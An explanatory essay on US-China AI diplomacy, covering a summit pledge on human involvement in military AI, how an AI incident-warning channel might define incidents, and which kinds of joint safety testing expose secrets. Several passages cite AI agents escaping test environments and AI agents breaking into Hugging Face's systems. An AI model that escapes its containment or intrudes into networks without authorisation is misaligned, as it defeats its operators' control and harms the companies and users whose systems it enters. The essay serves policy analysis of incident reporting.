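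The most concrete result concerned military AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement goes well beyond the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

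The Shenzhen agreement is also much vaguer, because armies make far more decisions than presidents make about using nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had already defined "meaningful human control" differently in their unofficial glossaries. Reports also differ on which decisions the agreement covers. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an agreement about major ones. He adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

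The presidents may meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as an incident?

The warning channel needs a definition more than any other part of the agreement, because officials will have to decide quickly whether to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would tell the other.

The two governments could start from the OECD's definition of an AI incident. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". Under the American proposal in September, the test was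 instead whether an incident threatened national security. The two approaches lead to different results in these invented cases.

| Event | OECD definition | Threat to national security? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI system illegally rejects loan applicants because of their sex | Incident | No |
| An AI agent tries to leave its test environment, and a filter stops it | Probably a hazard | Perhaps, if it reveals a dangerous ability |
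| AI agents shut down a foreign company's servers | Incident | Probably |
| A chatbot tells a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, but the police arrest him first | Probably a hazard | Yes |

A channel that used the OECD's definition of an incident would carry many reports of discrimination and faulty products, and could leave out the terrorist case because nobody had yet been harmed. The American wording would exclude the loan case. But each government decides what threatens its security, and may not want to admit that such a threat occurred.

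A breach in July 2026 shows how much would remain open. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models and data. If the agents damaged the company's systems or exposed private data, the breach would count as an OECD incident. If they did no harm, it would probably be only a hazard. The same breach is hard to classify under the American wording. One official in Washington could see it as one company's mistake affecting another, which the two could settle between themselves. Another could see it as proof that AI agents can break into a computer network when nobody wants them to, and regard that as a threat to national security whatever the damage.

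Beijing would have its own reasons to want a warning. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese users download them, so both groups would need to know whether an intruder could have altered any files. A definition that covered only harm inside the country where an incident began would exclude harm to these developers and users.

Timing would be another difficulty, because in the first hours after a breach the company may not know whether an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign state was responsible. If the definition required proof that AI caused the event, the warning might arrive after the other government had reacted, but if it required only suspicion, most warnings might be wrong.

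Differences in how the two governments report near misses would also make any comparison of their records misleading. Suppose agents escape their test environments 40 times a year in each country's laboratories, and 4 of those escapes do damage. If one government reports only the escapes that do damage and the other reports all of them, the first will send 4 warnings and the second will send 40. The second will appear ten times as careless, although the two records are identical, and it might then decide to report less.

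Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider agreeing on a definition of an AI incident a useful task for rivals. They point out that public databases rely on news articles and so omit incidents that companies keep to themselves. They think a reporting standard would have to specify the type and size of incident that parties must report, what information they should share, and with whom. The September texts specify only who receives the information, and only to the extent that the two governments will tell each other.

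A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a narrower model. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty depended on an incident's possible consequences, so the two countries did not need to list every fault a nuclear weapon could have. An AI version could require a warning whenever an AI system acts outside its operator's control and either affects computers or people in the other country or could look like an attack by a government. This definition would exclude the loan case but cover the shutdown of foreign servers if they were in the other country. It might also cover the Hugging Face breach if Chinese users' files were affected.

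Such a warning would be most valuable when a victim could mistake an accident for an attack. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, which is the problem Fearon described with announcements that a liar can make just as easily. The sender might have to supply logs that show what the agent did and when its operators tried to stop it. Those logs could also reveal how capable the agent was, so the government with the most advanced models would risk the most by sharing them.

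According to China's September text, the two countries' armed forces plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This agreement could overlap with the AI channel. If an AI-controlled drone crossed a border by mistake, officers might use the military line, officials might use the AI channel, or each group might assume that the other had sent the warning.

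### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

Some research supports the governments' caution. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of AI safety rivals could work on together without endangering themselves. They considered four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help a rival more than it helps the state that is ahead. It might also expose secrets about weapons, infrastructure or other sensitive technology, or let a partner do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

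They then assessed four areas of work for these risks and judged that cooperation would be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing a developer used | It confirms a claim instead of discovering something new | Inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment or security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance |
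| Protocols and best practices | Partners write down what both already know, and need no access to each other's systems | States promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | General testing software reveals few secrets | A partner uses the computers for harmful work or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Testing measures abilities and does not directly add to them | Test methods, sensitive questions or access to models help a rival |

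Two of their historical examples suggest why it helps to limit what a partner can learn. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries would be safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Observers could see enough to be reassured about large military movements, but not much more.

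An AI test could also reveal only a fixed level of detail. Testers might disclose a model's overall score but not its answers, or only whether it scored higher than an agreed open-weight model. The other government would learn roughly how dangerous the model was without seeing what it could do best.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that a rival could improve its own models with the techniques testers develop to elicit a model's best performance. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. They also worry that a good test of a dangerous ability would give anyone trying to build it a way to measure progress. A test of hacking could reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in computer systems, and a joint exercise might require privileged access to the model itself.

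Their elicitation example shows that elicitation can improve a model, but not that a government could have kept the improvement from its rival, because researchers had published the "think step by step" technique. Companies in both countries also have strong commercial reasons to find better prompts, and probably know most of the tricks that a government tester would use. The concern is more convincing for methods of defeating a model's safeguards or for specialised hacking tools.

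Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols are more political than research is, and that states and companies use standards to pursue their own interests. Trade rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Chinese bodies, for example, got an international telecommunications organisation to adopt standards that suited them, and could then impose those standards on foreign companies in China. The paper treats this as an exception, and finds that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

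It also compares the risks of the four areas but not their benefits. A protocol could be safe to share because it contains too little to be useful.

### Can rivals share a protocol without the secrets?

A test's sensitive content is mostly in its tasks, but nearly every part of its protocol also has some details that a government would want to withhold and others that it could publish. This makes the protocol harder to separate from the sensitive content in practice than in theory.

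| Part of the protocol | Fairly safe to share | Possibly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, and whether safeguards were on | How the safeguards work |
| Tasks | Subject, number and format | Questions about weapons |
| Prompts | General instructions and number of attempts | Wording that defeats safeguards |
| Tools | Types of tool and time limits | Specially built hacking software |
| Grading | Who grades, and the pass mark | Answer key |
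| Report | Scores and margins of error | Full logs |

The imaginary governments A and B each announced that a model had passed its biological-weapons test. They could use the information in the middle column to explain every difference between their two tests without revealing a question about viruses. The distinction between protocols and evaluations therefore mostly holds for interpreting a rival's claim.

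It helps less in making scores match, because testers need the details in the last column to reproduce a result. In the Network's pilot, different prompts changed one model's score on a reading test by more than nine points. If two rivals shared only general instructions, their scores on a secret test could easily differ by as much, and neither would know whether the other had used better prompts or easier questions.

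They could reduce this doubt by reporting how a model's score changed as testers worked on it. Suppose a Chinese team raised a model's score from 40% to 42% between its tenth and hundredth hour of work. American readers could infer that more work with the same methods would probably add little. If the score had risen from 40% to 60% and was still climbing, they would expect the model to be capable of more. The team could publish these figures without publishing any prompts. A dishonest team could invent them, just as it could invent the final score.

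The risk of sharing a test may depend more on its subject than on whether an agreement calls it a protocol or an evaluation. A joint test of whether an open-weight model gives biased answers would require no secret questions or privileged access. A detailed protocol for measuring how well a model attacks power stations could be much more dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid tests that reveal sensitive knowledge and start with subjects such as false or biased content. They also acknowledge that very specific protocols could expose secrets.

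However, bias and falsehood would be awkward subjects for Washington and Beijing to start with, because the two governments want different answers to some questions about China. They would have fewer political disagreements over mathematics, or over whether an agent obeys an order to stop. These subjects would also be technically harmless, though neither side would learn much about AI's dangers from a mathematics test.

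*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* defines "coordination" as acknowledging shared views or pursuing common goals separately, and "collaboration" as pursuing those goals through joint work. By these definitions, everything the two governments have announced about testing is coordination. Bessent's exchange of best practices would also fall mainly under protocols, one of the paper's two easier areas for cooperation.

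### Practising before an emergency

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Their argument applies to definitions as well as hotlines, because officials who first discover in a crisis that they mean different things by "incident" will have little time to agree on a meaning.

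The two governments could practise with invented cases, at almost no risk to their secrets. They might write 20 short descriptions of AI accidents, attacks and near misses. Officials in each country would then decide, without consulting the other side, which ones they would report. Suppose each side would report 10, and their decisions match on 16 of the 20 cases. Two teams that each picked 10 cases at random would match on 10 on average, so the officials have achieved 6 of the 10 possible agreements beyond chance.

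The four disputed cases would be the most useful result. If they all involved near misses, the negotiators would know which part of the definition to write first. If they involved hacking by agents that nobody had ordered to attack, the two sides could discuss what evidence would persuade them that the hacking was accidental. After agreeing on a definition, they could repeat the exercise with new cases to see whether the number of disputes fell.
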